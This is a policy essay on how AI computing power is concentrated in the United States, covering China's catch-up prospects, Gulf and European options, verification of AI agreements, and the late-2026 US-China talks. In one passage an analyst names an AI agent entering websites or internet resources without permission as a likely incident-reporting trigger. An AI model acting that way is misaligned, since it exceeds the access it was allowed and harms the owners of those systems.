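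Even so, the halt would not quickly put China ahead. China would need another 12 million H100e to match the existing American stock, and Huawei may produce up to 850,000 in 2026. Catching up would take 14 years at that rate, or about four if Huawei doubled its output every year. Both estimates assume that Huawei can get enough memory, that no chips wear out and that factories outside Taiwan add nothing to the American total.

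### What the war in Iran showed

The 2026 war in Iran affected AI through energy and investment as well as physical danger to buildings. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas exports, probably would not derail the growth of computing power but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

The first part of that judgment is easier to understand given that most of the chips are in the United States, far from the fighting. The second part concerns funding, which distance from the war does not protect. Gulf governments earn much of their money from exporting energy and have promised to invest heavily in American AI, so a war near their ports can reduce the funds available for a data center in Texas.

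The war also added a risk that countries hoping to host American chips cannot remove by behaving well. Even if the United Arab Emirates promises to keep chips out of China, it cannot guarantee that its neighbors will stay at peace.

### What can countries with few chips do?

A country without its own AI chips depends on a foreign supplier for access to frontier models. American rules on such countries have changed repeatedly. The US government abandoned its national caps on chips in May 2025, four months after announcing them, and in November 2026 it introduced licenses for Thailand and four other countries. It included Thailand even though Trump had signed a trade agreement with the country during a trip to Asia. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the details of that agreement as not yet final.

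#### A threat to stop building abroad

On November 20, Trump said that he would not let American companies build data centers in other countries and would put a "tremendous tax" on any that did. He gave no rate, start date or collection method for the tax, according to Republic World's *‘China Will Take All Of Them’*. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) notes that only Congress has the constitutional power to impose taxes, and that Trump said he had not discussed the idea with his cabinet.

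Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax” On Companies* (2026) reports that Trump had complained since September about Google's plan to spend €13 billion on AI infrastructure in Finland. A ban could cause trouble for European customers who must keep their data in Europe, because they could not switch to a data center in Virginia.

If Trump carried out the threat, fewer copies of American models would be stored abroad, which would remove some opportunities for theft. Other governments would also have more reason to look for another supplier. China could offer them little hardware for now, because Huawei cannot make enough chips even for Chinese customers. But China can offer models with published weights, which any country with some chips of its own can run.

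#### A national reserve

Running such a model for a whole country is much cheaper than training one. OpenAI serves about a billion users and had about 850,000 H100e for inference at the end of 2025, or 850 per million users. At that ratio, a country with 10 million users would need 8,500 H100e, which would cost $290 million at the H100's release price. Heavy use by AI agents would require far more chips.

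A government that owned these chips could keep a basic service going if a foreign supplier cut it off. The best published models are several months behind the frontier, which matters little for most office work but could matter a lot in defending against cyberattacks. Because the chips and their replacements would still come from abroad, a national reserve protects a country better against a sudden cutoff than against one that lasts for years.

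#### Europe: pooling resources

European countries could go further by acting together. The scenario *Europe 2031*, which bases its projections partly on Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, estimates that Europe now has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing power. Existing and announced projects would raise that share to 8% in 2028, but it would fall back to a little over 5% by 2031, even though Europe's capacity would grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21.

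If the world had 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, Europe's 5% share would be about 1.1 million. A project on the scale of Grok 4, including its experiments, might need about 800,000 for three months. Europe has enough chips in total, but the project would need nearly three quarters of them at once, and many belong to American companies or already serve customers.

*Europe 2031* also describes a more ambitious policy that would raise the share to 15% by 2031. That would take about 56 gigawatts, as much as all American data centers are expected to have by the end of 2026. Governments would have to build wherever they could find enough power, such as in the Nordic countries, which have hydropower, or France, which has nuclear plants. Because chip factories already run close to full capacity, most of the extra chips would be ones that would otherwise have gone to other countries.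 In the scenario, the American share falls by about 9 percentage points and the Chinese share by about 1.5.

Europe could use its place in the supply chain, above all ASML's lithography machines, as leverage to get those chips. The scenario's argument for having more computing power is partly defensive, since foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent with a large share of it. But this protection depends on who controls the data centers. A Google site in Finland adds to the computing power located in Europe, but Google can still decide which models run there.

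Pooling also raises the question of who would be in charge. In the scenario, France would have 37% of Europe's AI computing power in 2031, and Norway and Germany would have 9% each. A country that paid for chips in France would want a guarantee that it could still use them in a crisis, much like the guarantee Europe wants from the United States.

#### The United Arab Emirates: access in return for alignment

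The UAE traded security commitments and investment in the United States for access to chips and plans for a five-gigawatt campus. Few countries have enough money and energy to make a similar deal.

The bargain also depends on decisions that the American government can change. Trump announced the Abu Dhabi campus himself in 2025, and 18 months later he threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad. It is unclear whether the tax would cover a campus that an Emirati company builds and American companies operate. The UAE's best protection may be its large investments in American AI, because a cutoff would cost American companies money too.

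### Does concentration make agreements easier?

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to check that both sides were complying. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking chips and inspecting data centers. Large data centers are easy to find, and with most of the chips in one country, inspectors would deal with fewer governments.

The size of the American stock also makes the count harder. If an agreement banned secret training runs on the scale of Grok 4, each such run would need about 160,000 H100s for three months. That is 8% of a Chinese stock equivalent to 2 million H100s, but only about 1% of an American stock equivalent to 14 million. To rule out such a run, inspectors would therefore have to account for 92% of China's chips and almost 99% of America's. China's chips are hard to count for a different reason, which is that nobody has a good list of the smuggled ones. Epoch AI's low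 and high estimates of smuggling differ by the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s, enough for eight such runs.

Even a perfect count of the chips would not show what they were being used for. To confirm that a data center is not training a forbidden model, inspectors would need records of the work or access to the machines. Either could reveal a developer's methods, and an inspector may learn enough to help another state build such a model. The United States would probably be more reluctant to let inspectors in because it has the most to lose from theft.

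The two countries would also want different limits. If each agreed to use no more than 2 million H100e, the United States would give up its lead and have to switch off 12 million H100e, which would have cost about $400 billion at the H100's release price, while China would switch off none. If each switched off half, the United States would still have seven times as much computing power as China, and China would have to accept that disadvantage permanently.

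A narrower agreement, such as a ban on certain uses or a requirement to test models before release, could avoid this problem because neither country would have to give up chips. It would be harder to verify, since inspectors would have to examine how the chips are used instead of counting them.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

The talks between the United States and China in late 2026 dealt with accidents and military decisions, and neither government announced any agreement on chips or model theft. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up".

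The incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission.

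A warning channel between the United States and China is poorly suited to dealing with the theft of model weights. The United States would be unlikely to tell China that it had noticed Chinese spies, because that would help them avoid detection next time. But if criminals stole a dangerous model, both governments might have good reason to share a warning.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. At their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The next day Trump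 announced that they would also set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be.

American officials described chip sales mainly as Washington's decision. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he added that China would then make its own. A future administration could change these limits without breaking any promise to Beijing.

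Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that these limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted the Chinese economist Cui Fan, who thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China has little reason to accept limits on AI development on those terms. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

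### Is it dangerous for one country to lead by so much?

Concentration gives a few organizations great power over everyone else's access to AI. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, and a handful of developers decide what the best models may be used for. This is a worry for Americans as well as foreigners, because if such models come to do much of the work of armies, police forces and civil services, whoever controls them will depend less on soldiers and officials, who can now refuse orders.

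Supporters of an American lead reply that it allows time for safety work. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, while two countries that were nearly level would both cut corners on safety. For example, a country six months ahead could delay a model for three months of testing and still be ahead.

The argument assumes that the leading country will use its extra time for caution. In September, Trump cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". American companies also compete with one another. If OpenAI delays a model for three months, it may still be ahead of China but no longer ahead of Anthropic and Google. A national lead gives American developers time for caution only if they agree to wait together or the government makes them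 wait.
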